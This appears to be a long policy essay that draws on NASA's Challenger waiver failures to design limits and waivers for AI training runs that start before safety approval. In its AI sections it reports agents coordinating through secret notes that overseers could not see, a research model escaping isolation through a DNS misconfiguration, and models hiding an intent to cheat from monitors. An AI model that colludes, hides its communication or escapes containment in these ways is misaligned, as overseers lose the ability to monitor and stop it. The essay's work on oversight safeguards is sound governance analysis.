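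NASA classified parts by what would happen if they failed. A Criticality 1R part had a backup, but losing both could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 1 meant that a single failure could do so. NASA first listed the joint as 1R, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure had built up. After more tests, Marshall changed the listing to Criticality 1 in December 1982.

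The joint now did not meet a program rule that shuttle systems must be able to have a failure and still end the mission safely, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Arnold Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, two shuttle managers, told the commission that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied that the waiver was connected to the flight.

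Thiokol's written justification relied partly on the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had flown safely with one O-ring in each joint. The comparison was weak because Titan's tightly fitting insulation kept most of the pressure off the ring, while the shuttle's rings had to withstand it.

Several managers also doubted that the risk they were waiving was real. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle program at the time, testified that he expected the second ring to work unless the parts fit together badly. Thiokol and Marshall kept classifying the joint as 1R in their paperwork, and one tracking system still listed it that way five weeks after the accident. A person who signs a risk acceptance while privately assuming that the backup works hasn't really accepted the risk.

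### How damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. The review before the next flight did not cover the damage.

After gas damaged two more rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held the pressure. NASA therefore accepted some erosion as safe, with a margin of about 5%. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, but Thiokol had assumed in its calculation that the first ring had sealed to begin with.

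A leak test was probably making the damage more common. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the first ring. During the first nine flights, when the test pressure was usually 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, inspectors found only one damaged ring in the joints between the cases. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds, more than half the missions had trouble in those joints. Thiokol and NASA knew that higher pressure made more holes, but they kept the pressure at 200 pounds because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

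### Six waivers of one launch constraint

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart the joint between the case and nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest predicted maximum, and had also damaged the second O-ring.

In July, Marshall's booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy and the center's problem assessment committee imposed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question.

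Mulloy could also lift the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint required him to check, before each launch, whether recent damage was within past experience. This test was much weaker than the written one, because a flight could pass even if everyone expected more erosion.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to Mulloy that because NASA's erosion forecast had been so wrong for the nozzle joint, it should also have doubted its forecast for the joints between the cases. Mulloy answered that the April ring had been faulty from the start, that putty had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak check, and that checking at 200 pounds would prevent a repeat. Technicians were already checking the joints between the cases at that pressure. But those joints had no launch constraint, and the commission's investigators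 found that one of them destroyed Challenger. The six waivers therefore did not directly permit the fatal defect, but grounding the shuttle until engineers understood the seals would also have stopped Challenger from launching.

That summer, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that the same failure in a joint between the cases could kill people, and he asked for a dedicated team to work on it. Thiokol set one up, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a memo with "HELP!" and complained that the team was constantly being delayed. Flights continued, so nobody had to finish the repair before the next launch.

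According to the Presidential Commission, three of the people most responsible for launching did not know about the constraint or the six waivers: Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at headquarters; Aldrich, by then the shuttle program manager; and Gene Thomas, the launch director. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level.

Headquarters did know about the erosion itself. At a briefing there in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall described every known case of damage and recommended continuing to fly while they worked on a solution. The commission thought NASA had learned enough at the briefing that it should have required a repair before the next flight.

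The constraint then disappeared from the records. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for at least six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the erosion problem although he was still helping to solve it. When Rogers asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he refused the request, but the tracking system's staff marked the problem closed on January 23. He blamed this mistake for the constraint's absence from Challenger's readiness review, but it cannot be the whole explanation because the main review had already taken place on January 15. Mulloy said the constraint was still in effect and that he waived it for Challenger as well, but the commission found no record of that waiver.

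### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. A cold ring is stiffer and follows moving metal more slowly. In a bench test at 75 degrees, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, although in flight it had to seal within a fraction of a second.

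The NASA managers on the conference call were unconvinced. George Hardy, an engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy recalled arguing that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before launch, and that a 53-degree limit might ground the shuttle until April.

They also pointed out that gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75 degrees. But they compared only the flights with damage. If they had included the undamaged ones, they would have seen that the O-rings had heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all four at 63 degrees or below.

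Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. Lund testified that the company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night he felt it had to prove the motor would fail. His engineers could not prove this, because the joints had held on all 24 earlier flights.

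When the call resumed, Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke.

Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich, the program manager. They told him that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships away and that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes, and he decided to launch anyway. They did not mention the O-rings, so he accepted a financial risk without hearing about the risk to the crew.

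NASA had been waiving written requirements for nearly three years, but this decision, the most dangerous one, did not need a waiver. Mulloy testified that this was because NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints. The commission put the joint temperature at launch at 31 degrees.

### Broken communication or a new normal?

The commission put much of the blame on poor communication. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. It also thought the launch would probably not have happened if senior officials had known the engineers' views. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the recommendation against launching below 53 degrees. His claim is believable because a launch director can act on a clear temperature limit, though it was easy to make afterwards.

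In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake but that NASA's managers were not guilty of misconduct. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she had set out to test whether they were, and she held that misconduct required breaking rules. After years in the archives, she found a group that had followed its procedures.

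She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually start treating departures from their own standards as normal. Engineers would see a sign of danger, acknowledge it officially, study it, and accept the risk. After the shuttle flew and returned, they would compare the next damage they found with what they had just accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage. Nobody had to feel reckless, because each step was small and had a technical argument behind it.

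The commission, too, found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Commission member and physicist Richard Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. The disagreement matters most for deciding what to fix. NASA needed to get warnings to senior managers if the main fault was communication, but if Vaughan is right, those managers might have read the same reassuring analysis and approved the flights themselves.

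Vaughan's account explains the six waivers better than the commission's does, because the shuttle kept flying after headquarters heard about the erosion in August 1985. The commission's account is stronger on the night before the launch, when a plain recommendation not to launch never reached the people who could have acted on it. NASA also did not follow every procedure, since Marshall failed to report the launch constraint as the rules required.

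The problem outlasted the first round of reforms. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* extends Vaughan's thesis to the shuttle Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. NASA had gradually come to treat foam strikes as normal, much as it had treated damaged O-rings.

### Why the waivers failed as a safeguard

Mulloy could renew his waiver indefinitely without stronger evidence or a more senior signature. Each safe return made the next renewal easier, even though any O-ring damage found afterward was a warning. An AI developer's waiver would need a limit on renewals for the same reason.

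NASA could see erosion get worse for almost three years without anyone having to sign the 1983 waiver again. The commission's account mentions no date on which the waiver would expire and no amount of damage that would cancel it.

Mulloy was also the wrong person to lift the constraint, because he was responsible for having the boosters ready on time. The Presidential Commission described "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. Independent safety staff might have resisted that pressure, but the Commission noted that Marshall's safety director reported to the head of engineering and that nobody invited a safety specialist to the January 27 call.

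Senior managers had little chance of discovering the waivers on their own. NASA had cut its reporting requirements in 1983. Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly problem list to the Johnson Space Center, where Aldrich worked, and that copy went to an engineer in flight control.

### What NASA's rules require now

After the accident, NASA reorganized the shuttle program's management and communications together. GAO reported that NASA was also setting up a system to notify managers of waived inspections. NASA's 2022 rules on risk acceptance require much more.

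Making one person answerable for each risk acceptance would have changed little in 1985, because Mulloy already had sole responsibility for lifting the constraint. The requirement to record assumptions and when to recheck them would have helped more. Mulloy would also have had to show that NASA had done everything practical to reduce the risk, which would have been hard while Thiokol's repair team was begging for help.

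NASA's current rules on dissent would have made the biggest difference. In 1986 Reinartz took silence on a conference call as agreement. NASA's specialists must now each say whether they concur. Under that rule, a refusal that night would have sent the dispute up to Aldrich. Boisjoly worked for a contractor, though, so one of NASA's own specialists might have had to take up his objection.

The astronauts' official representatives must now also consent to the risk, so NASA has to tell the astronauts what could go wrong. John Young, who was chief of the astronaut office in 1986, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal" because no one he knew had heard of the problem.

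None of this guarantees that the specialists will see the danger. During Thiokol's break, Hardy discussed the data with several key advisers at Marshall, and he testified that none disagreed with him. If NASA had needed only their agreement, it would probably have launched anyway.

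## Which AI work can start early and which safety functions cannot be waived

NASA's managers used waivers to set aside a requirement that protected the shuttle's crew. An AI developer that wants to start work early needs to decide beforehand which work is harmless enough and which safeguards nobody may waive. Three questions can sort the work:

1. Could it harm anyone outside the company before approval?
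2. Could the company fully undo it?
3. Would it create something dangerous to hold, such as model weights that thieves could copy?

An at-risk start is reasonable if the work can't hurt outsiders, the company can undo it, and it creates nothing dangerous. Constructing a reactor building meets these conditions until the fuel arrives, and making a batch of vaccine meets them while the batch waits in a warehouse for release.

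If a stage fails, the developer may still be able to do the work, but someone with authority has to approve its safety first. Someone outside the project team should also check the answers, because a team that wants to start will be tempted to call its own work harmless. Outside evaluators, such as the four firms working with OpenAI, could help. Those firms' access can include checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

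Asking these questions before training makes sense only if a model can be dangerous before its release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can, because an advanced system might escape control during development or thieves might steal it to help make weapons. The paper contrasts this with a system that screens job candidates, where the danger comes from how people use it. The general-purpose model underlying that system may already pose a risk in training, as it develops abilities that could help it deceive people or get around safety measures.

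No developer or regulator appears to have published a list of which stages may start at risk, so the verdicts in this table are inferences.

| Stage | Could it harm outsiders first? | Can the developer undo it? | Dangerous to hold? | At-risk start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and data centers | Hardly | Mostly, by resale or reuse | No | Yes |
| Data preparation | Rarely | Yes | Only hazardous material | Yes, with exceptions |
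| Building training environments | Not until a model runs in them | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Small trial runs | Unlikely, if isolated | Yes | No, if the model stays weak | Yes, within limits |
| Isolated pretraining | Unlikely | Yes, unless thieves copy the weights | Yes, from some unknown point | Disputed: yes, up to a capability limit |
| RL runs with tools | Yes | Not the model's actions outside | Yes | No |
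| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Not if containment fails | Yes | No, but reviewers can approve them separately |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Public release | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Release of weights | Yes | No | Yes, for everyone who downloads them | No |

### Preparation and small trials

Buying chips and constructing buildings is the easiest work to justify starting early. But the developer should settle the security design before it builds because, as OpenAI found, strengthening the isolation of systems already in use is slow and expensive. An idle data center also loses money every day, so this stage, though harmless in itself, may create much of the sunk-cost pressure on whoever must approve the training run.

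Most data preparation is harmless too. The exceptions are collections that would help an attacker even without a model, such as working software exploits or detailed methods for altering viruses. A developer should need approval to assemble those.

A training environment is a set of tasks, tools and automated graders that a model practices with during reinforcement learning. Engineers can build one without the new model and test it with an older, approved model. This work is probably the best use of time spent waiting for a decision, because a badly designed grader can teach a model to cheat.

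OpenAI and Anthropic both continued small-scale training or research while their largest runs were on hold. That is some evidence that small trials can be safe to continue, but even a short, cheap RL run on a powerful base model might produce a model that is skilled at hacking. A developer should therefore define a "small" trial by what the model can do rather than by its cost. The trial model's dangerous abilities should stay clearly below those of models the company already has approval to hold, and it should have no live internet access.

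### Pretraining is the hard case

During pretraining a model only predicts text and has no tools, so on an isolated cluster it has little opportunity to harm anyone. The developer can also delete the model if approval never comes. Pretraining would be well suited to an at-risk start if nobody could steal the weights.

Leading developers differ on which training must wait for safety sign-off. Anthropic held back pretraining, while the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cover only RL runs.

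OpenAI's later proposal for capability limits could also restrict pretraining. InfoCom reported that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pretraining directly improves that ability, so a model could approach a limit partway through pretraining, and its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before continuing.

RogerDearnaley suggests in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that theft may also be becoming more attractive, because a Chinese company that can't imitate an American model has more reason to steal it.

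The possibility that a model will learn to deceive people is a strong reason for a review before anyone gives the model tools, but a weaker reason to delay pretraining, as long as the model stays isolated and can't act.

The best compromise is probably to let pretraining begin at the company's financial risk, but only until the new model is as capable as one the company already has approval to hold. Suppose reviewers have approved the security around its current model, and a new 90-day run will match that model on day 30. The company can start immediately but must stop on day 30 unless it has approval for the rest. If approval takes 42 days, the run pauses for 12 days and finishes on day 102. It would have finished on day 132 if the company had waited for approval before starting, so the early start saves 30 days.

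The company has to measure what a thief could do with the weights, which may be more than the unfinished model seems able to do. A model fresh from pretraining often performs badly on tests because nobody has trained it to follow instructions, and a thief could add that training fairly cheaply. The company should give its test copies some of this training before comparing them with the approved model, and leave a margin for error.

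Anyone who thinks the security around today's models is inadequate will reject this compromise, and they may be right. The compromise works only if reviewers had good reasons to approve that security. If they merely accepted whatever the company had, pretraining should wait.

### Work that has to wait

An RL run with tools needs approval before it starts because the model acts while it learns, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Isolation reduces the danger, but it isn't yet reliable enough to replace a sign-off. According to IT之家, the research model that reached the internet in September exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

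RL without tools is closer to pretraining, because a model that only writes answers to mathematics problems can't contact anyone directly. Its output might still exploit a flaw in the program that processes it, and OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that a model could compromise this way. With that isolation in place, the same capability limit as for pretraining seems reasonable.

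Reviewers need the results of dangerous-capability tests before they can approve other work, but the tests can themselves cause harm. A test of hacking skill, for example, can end in a real break-in. Reviewers can approve the test environment in advance for models up to a stated capability level. The developer can then test each new checkpoint without waiting for another approval, as long as neither the environment nor the level changes.

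Internal deployment can create risks outside the company, since employees may connect the model to the internet as well as to the company's own code. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems in-house for long periods to help build the next ones, with less and less human oversight. Such systems could have broad permissions and might establish themselves outside the company without regulators noticing. Their work is also hard to undo, because deleting a model does not reverse the thousands of changes it may have made to the company's software.

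Public release exposes users and the people they deal with to risk, so even a limited first release needs approval on safety grounds. The need is clearest when the weights are published, because no plan could reverse that.

### Six functions that no waiver may set aside

Six safety measures should not be waived for any early start that involves training or running a model: isolation from outside networks, monitoring, security of the weights, the authority and means to stop, incident reporting, and the evaluations that set the level of protection. Alignment is not on the list because nobody can verify it when training begins.

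Isolation has to work from the first hour because a developer can't reverse an escape. OpenAI now cuts its training clusters off from the internet, runs jobs in virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a job from the real one), and has models try to communicate with agents from which they should be isolated. Those communication tests matter because a barrier around the cluster would not stop agents inside it from working together. Fortune reported that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving secret notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

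Those months are also the best argument for monitoring every run from the start. A developer who starts monitoring only after a run looks dangerous will miss the behavior that made it dangerous. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

Monitoring will probably get harder, as OpenAI has found that more capable models are more difficult to monitor. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing its first proposed capability limit to focus on whether developers can still monitor the model. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. Records from the beginning of a run would help a developer notice when a model stops revealing its intentions.

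Of the safety functions, developers are most likely to postpone securing the weights, because they can always claim that the model isn't worth stealing yet. A waiver should never allow weaker security than reviewers have approved for the company's current model, even in the early weeks, when the new model is far less capable. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to secure their plants properly, and they want AI companies to remain similarly responsible for misuse. This would be fair, since the developer decides how well to protect the weights.

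A person on duty must be able to halt the work without permission from the team running it. Some stops should also be automatic. OpenAI's system now halts a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A developer should test both the manual and automatic stops on a harmless job before the real run begins.

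Incident reports have to reach someone outside the project from the first day. Otherwise a team can get used to small breaches, as NASA did with damaged O-rings. Outsiders also need early warning so that they can protect themselves. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. These are allegations, but prompt reporting should reveal a long series of incidents before a serious attack occurs.

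Evaluations determine how strong the other safeguards have to be. In August, OpenAI tightened the protection around Astra based on expert assessments and only a few days of test results. If it had left those tests until the end of training, it would have kept using weaker protection until then. METR finds that company policies typically schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. A developer starting at risk should set the test dates before the run and stop the run if it misses one.

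A safeguard can still be necessary when another one is excellent. For instance, a run designed to be completely isolated still needs monitoring, because that is how the developer would find out that the isolation had failed. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Can a developer pay for the harm instead?

Some developers may want to start riskier work early and promise to pay for any damage. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, demands a guarantee that RL won't interfere with outsiders, which rules out such an offer. If a laboratory finds it hard to give that guarantee and still do good RL, Heelan considers that the laboratory's problem. thezvi's own rule would permit the offer if the damage is limited and the developer pays for it, though he understands why people object when a company leaves others to bear part of the cost.

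Heelan is right that the developer should carry the burden, since the outsiders never agreed to the experiment. But nobody can guarantee that a run will cause no interference, so a strict reading of his rule would end RL with tools for now. Most businesses work under a looser rule. A delivery company can't promise that its vans will never hit a parked car, and the public tolerates this because the damage is limited and the company carries insurance. thezvi's rule suits AI accidents of that size, such as an agent that overloads a small shop's website for an afternoon.

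His rule fails when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than its $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk, it would be worth buying for society, but a company that considered only its own losses would refuse.

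Kierans and colleagues say an accident in either nuclear power or AI could cost more than any industry could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage from a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can count on getting some money quickly, but the cap does not reduce the damage. An exposure cap in a waiver likewise limits what the developer spends but not the damage its model might cause, and no payment can compensate people who have died.

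The law may not make a company pay for damage it causes, even if the company can afford to. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants developers to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that took reasonable care and still damaged someone's systems might owe nothing. Amodei and thezvi both think liability is necessary but can't ensure safety by itself. To meet thezvi's condition that OpenAI pay, the company would have to promise to cover the damage regardless of fault, preferably with insurance or money set aside.

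Fault-based liability is more useful for enforcing the excluded functions. In a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly sailed without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skipped monitoring therefore couldn't safely rely on the defense that its rivals skipped it too.

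thezvi's rule doesn't cover unlimited damage, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the damage has a limit. A developer has little basis for claiming one unless its isolation, monitoring and means of stopping all work, and before sign-off its reviewers have not yet decided whether they do. Even if thezvi is right about how much damage reviewers should eventually accept, a promise to pay can't justify starting before they have made that decision.

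## How to write and limit a waiver for an AI training run

A developer that wants to begin isolated pretraining before its own rules allow has no published AI waiver to copy, so it has to infer a design from precedent. The best precedents are the preliminary requests at the Vogtle nuclear plant, NASA's rules on accepting risk, and two US government systems for deciding who may sign.

Suppose a company wants to pretrain a new model, B, while its safety panel is still reviewing the run. The panel has already approved the security around the company's current model, A. The run will take twelve weeks, and the company expects B to become as capable as A in about week nine. The waiver could read:

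1. *Work covered.* The company may pretrain Model B on the isolated cluster from March 1, using the attached code and data. It may not give the model tools, begin reinforcement learning, or use the model for anything except scheduled tests.
2. *Approval still missing.* The safety panel has not approved this run and may refuse it. Silence is not approval.
3. *Excluded functions.* On February 27 the head of security tested all six excluded functions on this cluster and found them working. This waiver relaxes none of them.
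4. *Exposure cap.* The company may spend no more than $100 million on the run before approval.
5. *Expiry.* This permission ends on April 5.
6. *Stop conditions.* The run stops at the cap, at expiry, or when a checkpoint comes within the agreed margin of Model A. It also stops if an excluded function fails or the team misses a scheduled test.
7. *Reversal plan.* If the panel refuses, the company locks the weights away that day and deletes every copy within 30 days, along with anything made from them.
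8. *Signatures.* The chief financial officer accepts the possible loss. The chief safety officer permits the early start.
9. *Dissent.* Each specialist consulted has written "agree" or "disagree", with reasons. The chief executive has ruled on any disagreement about safety.
10. *Notice.* The safety panel, the board of directors and the outside evaluators have copies.

If the missing approval must come from a regulator, no company officer can waive it. The regulator would have to permit the early start, as the NRC did at Vogtle.

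### The work and the missing approval

The waiver has to describe the work narrowly enough that someone can tell when the team has gone beyond it. The UK Ministry of Defence procedure *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* warns that later modifications can invalidate an earlier acceptance of risk. Engineers adjust AI training runs constantly, so the waiver should list the changes the team may make freely, such as restarting after a hardware fault or lowering the learning rate. A larger model, a new source of data or a new network connection should end the permission.

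Under clause 2, silence is not approval. The waiver needs this clause because reviewers often run late. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 US drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a company can treat a missed deadline as consent, the hardest cases are the most likely to get through, because they take the longest to review.

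The clause should also list the questions the panel has not yet settled. The company can reasonably risk the first month of training if the only open question is whether its forecast of Model B's final abilities is sound, but it should not start if the panel still doubts that the cluster is secure.

### Confirming the excluded functions

Someone outside the project has to test the six functions shortly before the job starts, on the machines that will run it. A certificate from last year's cluster is not enough. The tester should stop a harmless job and actually try to reach the internet from those machines.

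The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as the standard MIL-STD-882E, has a useful rule for safety checks that haven't been done. It treats the chance of a software failure as very hard to estimate, because past data on other programs is of little use for a new one. It therefore sorts software by how much control it has and how bad an accident could be. For the most dangerous combinations, such as software that controls hazardous equipment without anyone able to intervene, incomplete safety analysis automatically counts as a high risk. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the high risk.

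An AI waiver should treat an untested safeguard as a failed one. Otherwise a team could write "no known problems" about a monitoring system that nobody has switched on.

The company also should not be able to make up for weakening one excluded function by strengthening another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established practice called "globally at least equivalent", in which an organization accepts a higher risk in one place because it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. That can be sensible for risks measurable on the same scale. But doubling the monitoring does not make up for weak protection of the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model beyond the reach of the company's monitoring.

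### The cap, the date and the stop

The exposure cap should count everything the company spends on the run before approval, including staff and reserved machines. The company should also state the cap as an amount of computing, so that a team can't fit more computing under it by charging itself a low internal price. If time on the cluster is scarce, a third limit on machine time would protect other work, including safety research.

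The waiver also needs an end date, because a spending cap alone would let a small, slow run continue for months without approval. In the example, the company would reach the $100 million cap after four weeks of uninterrupted training, and the end date allows one more week for breakdowns.

The cluster's scheduling software should enforce both limits. The Department of Defense ranks safety measures by effectiveness, from removing the hazard at the top to signs, procedures and training at the bottom. It advises against relying on the bottom group alone for its two most severe categories of accident. A memo asking engineers to stop at $100 million is in that bottom group, and they would receive it just as the run was starting to look promising.

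A missed test or a failed safeguard should stop the run before anyone discusses the cause. US agencies can name events that require an immediate review of an approved computer system while it keeps running. That is reasonable because somebody has already judged the system safe enough. Nobody has made that judgment about a run that starts before approval, so it should stay stopped during the investigation.

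### Undoing the run

Deleting a model is cheaper than digging up a foundation, but it is harder to prove. A long run produces many checkpoints, and engineers copy them to test machines and backups. The company therefore has to record every copy from the first day, because it may never find them all if it starts only after safety sign-off is refused.

The plan also has to cover what the model has produced. If the company used Model B to write training data for Model C, some of Model B's abilities could survive in Model C after Model B is deleted. The waiver should require the company to delete that data and any model trained on it. Engineers may keep what they learned about training, such as which settings made the run unstable, because they can't unlearn it and it's usually harmless.

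A thirty-day deadline for deleting a refused model gives the company time to appeal or propose changes while the weights stay locked away. Without a deadline, the company could keep the model for years and apply again whenever the standard looked weaker. Logs and test results should be kept after the deletion, because they may explain the refusal and help the next panel.

### Two ways to decide who signs

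The Department of Defense requires more senior officials to sign off on higher risks. Engineers rate how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, then use a table to find the risk level. An accident that could kill someone is rated catastrophic. If it is likely to happen at some point in the equipment's life, the risk is high. If it is unlikely but possible, the risk is serious, and if it is so unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen, the risk is medium. Under the department's acquisition rules in 2013, a program manager could accept low and medium risks, but a serious risk needed approval from a program executive officer, and a high risk needed approval from the top acquisition official of the military service or agency.

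The person accepting the risk must do so before exposing anyone to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people exposed must also formally agree. This representative must have equivalent rank, since a junior officer would find it hard to refuse a general.

An acceptance can cover a single event, such as a flight test, with a specified set of hardware and software. The standard's general rules set no expiry date, but they require a new acceptance if someone discovers a new hazard or finds that a known one is worse than the department thought. This works only if somebody notices the change and reports it, and that process failed with the shuttle's O-rings.

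US federal agencies approve their computer systems under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One senior person, called the authorizing official, decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. The official must first consult whoever manages risk across the agency. A representative may prepare the analysis, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk.

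NIST is more specific about conditions and time limits than the military standard. The written decision includes the terms for running the system, any events that would trigger a review, and normally a termination date. The official can change the date at any time if concern about the system grows, and can withdraw the authorization if the system's owner breaks the terms. Letting the monitoring lapse may be enough to justify withdrawal. A template from the IRS, the US tax agency, authorizes a system for three years and requires at least quarterly reports on unfinished repairs.

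An official can leave out the termination date only if the system has passed a complete initial review and continuous monitoring supplies enough information to keep judging the risk. A training run still waiting for its first approval hasn't passed that review, so its waiver always needs a termination date.

The federal rules also let an official authorize a short test in live conditions before all the safeguards are in place, for only as long as the test requires. The official can limit the number of users and the hours, switch off functions that don't need testing, and add monitoring. An AI waiver could copy those restrictions, but it should not copy the permission to run with safeguards missing, because the federal official has already examined and accepted the safety risk, while the AI company's panel is still deciding.

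### Adapting the signatures

The military approach is easy to adapt to financial risk. A research director might accept a loss of up to $10 million and the chief financial officer up to $100 million, while only the board could accept a larger loss. These figures are illustrative, and a small company would need lower ones.

Copying the military severity table as well would be a mistake, because the table puts an accident that causes $10 million or more of damage in the same category as a death. That may help engineers decide which hazards to fix first, but the waiver should never put financial risk and safety risk on one scale.

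Also, no one in the company can represent the people exposed to the risk, as the military's representative does. So if the specialists think the early work could harm outsiders, a waiver is the wrong document, and the work needs approval before it starts.

The federal approach provides the named person, the written terms and the end date. Its weakness is that the authorizing official has to balance security against the agency's mission and business needs. In an AI company, one person would have to weigh security against the value of an early launch. Requiring two signatures avoids this. The chief financial officer decides only whether the company can afford the loss, the chief safety officer decides only whether the work meets the waiver's conditions, and either can refuse to sign.

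The safety panel does not sign the waiver, because if it did, it might feel foolish refusing the run a month later. But it should be able to stop the run at any time without having to give more than a one-line reason.

### Dissent and notice

For disputes about safety, the waiver should copy NASA's current rule that a decision goes up a level if a specialist refuses to agree to it. Disputes about money only need to be recorded, because the chief financial officer has the authority to take risks with the company's own funds.

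The chief executive is poorly placed to judge the safety disputes, since they usually want the model most. A committee of independent directors would be better if the company has one that can meet within a day or two. Either way, the safety panel should receive the dissent unedited, because it needs to weigh an engineer's doubt about the isolation in making its own decision.

Under the federal rules, the system's owner receives the decision and acknowledges its terms, and other officials can obtain it. Agencies also record each system's status in a central register. For an AI waiver, the engineers on duty should get a copy too, since they will see when the run is approaching a limit.

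Outside evaluators need the full text of the waiver to check that the company kept to it. For the public, the company could publish the cap, the dates and the outcome, leaving out details that would help a thief. Publication would discourage vague claims that a run was "conditionally approved".

### What four weeks are worth

The company still has to decide whether starting early is worth the financial risk. Suppose training costs $25 million a week, the panel expects to decide in four weeks, and finishing a week sooner is worth $40 million.

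If the panel approves, the company has gained four weeks, worth $160 million. The $100 million it spent in the meantime is not an extra cost, because it would have had to pay for those weeks of training anyway. If the panel refuses, the company deletes the model and loses the $100 million. With *p* as the chance of refusal, the expected gain in millions of dollars is:

160(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

At a 20% chance of refusal, the gain is $128 million minus $20 million, or $108 million. It falls to zero when the chance of refusal is about 62%.

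The expected gain therefore depends heavily on the chance of refusal. At the 39% approval rate that England's building regulator had in August 2025, the early start would roughly break even. At the regulator's late-2026 rate of 40 approvals out of 42, the expected gain would be almost $148 million. A company with a few large runs a year has no such statistics, so its estimate of *p* will be partly a guess, probably made by someone who wants to start the run.

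The other figures are uncertain too. If, after a refusal, the company could reuse half of what it had spent, it would lose only $50 million and break even at a 76% chance of refusal. If it has already paid for the computers and has nothing else to run on them, it would lose even less. But a week's delay may cost much less than $40 million if the model still has months of later training and testing ahead. An early start to pretraining saves no time if the company then has to wait for some other stage.

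### If the review takes eight weeks

If the panel needs eight weeks instead of four and the run continues, the company's exposure doubles to $200 million. With a $100 million cap, training pauses after four weeks until the panel finishes. The table shows the expected gain in each case, in millions of dollars.

| Chance of refusal | Decision after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks, no cap | After 8 weeks, $100M cap |
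|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 147 | 294 | 147 |
| 20% | 108 | 216 | 108 |
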